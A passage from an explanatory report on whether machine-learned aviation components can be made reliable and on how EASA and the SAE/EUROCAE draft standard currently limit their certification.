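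Bensalem and colleagues would accept only part of this. They think engineers can build ultra-reliable software, though not easily, because they have specifications and requirements to work from. They say learned models lack these, and that training is too complex to make up for it. But Bensalem and colleagues also say that people turn to machine learning where programming a function is impossible. This weakens the comparison, because there is no reliable handwritten program for recognising pedestrians to compare a learned model with. A handwritten program that searched images for long white lines might well have followed the same misleading runway marking.

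How well engineers can know a component seems to depend at least as much on its inputs as on whether it was learned. They can test a small learned policy for x' = x + u at every thousandth from −5 to 5 with 10,001 evaluations, and then they know it about as well as a handwritten formula. The classifier in the taxiing study takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so each image is 150,528 numbers. Chakraborty and colleagues searched through aircraft positions instead of images, but their simulator covered only three times of day and two kinds of cloud, while a real runway also has rain, tyre marks and other aircraft.

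The reply is therefore largely right about failures without broken parts, rates that depend on the surroundings, harmless errors and shared mistakes, where learning makes an old problem more common or harder to measure. It is less convincing for a network that combines mode logic, control and protection, because engineers could inspect the parts of the handwritten law, but the network may have no such parts. A difference of degree can also change what engineers can do. They can design a monitor for each of a handful of known limits, but for thousands of unknown ones they need a monitor that works without the limits being identified first, such as the runtime assurance described earlier.

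### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation authorities have responded mainly by keeping learned components away from the most critical functions. EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI cooperates with them and may act under their oversight, and Level 3 AI may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels describe a system's role and are separate from software assurance levels A to E.

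EASA's March 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. For now, EASA does not accept applications whose learned parts need assurance level A or B, because it has little operational experience with learned parts and no agreed way to meet some of the harder objectives. The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE also goes no higher than level C. It covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that do not change in use. Neither document would cover a learned version of an airliner's fly-by-wire control law, because its failure could destroy the aircraft.

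Within these limits, EASA expects applicants to establish their own taxonomy of a learned component's failures and to evaluate how they could detect each failure mode. It does not prescribe the classes. It also expects monitoring for inputs outside the conditions the component was designed for. EASA considers such monitoring fairly simple when the inputs are a few sensor readings but much more complicated when they are images.

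Most of the documents are still unfinished:

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | published in March 2024 |
| EASA's first proposed rules on AI | general standards for AI that assists people or works with them | published in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | published in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
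| ARP6983 / ED-324 | supervised learning without changes in use, up to level C | draft, due by 31 December 2026 |
| Analysis of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning | draft, due by 30 June 2027 |

According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, as of September 2026 EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the proposed rules. A second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Manufacturers do not always have to wait for this, because EASA already applies its concept papers to some certification projects through special conditions, which are tailor-made rules like the one the FAA wrote for the HeliSAS autopilot.

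EASA's proposed Issue 03, the last concept paper in its current plan (EASA, 2026), covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent, so there may be no pilot to take over from a failed controller.

The joint standard has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee still aimed to publish in June 2026. The later date in the table comes from EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue of the standard. Until that is published, the standard does not cover policies trained by trial and error, however small the network or minor the consequences of failure.
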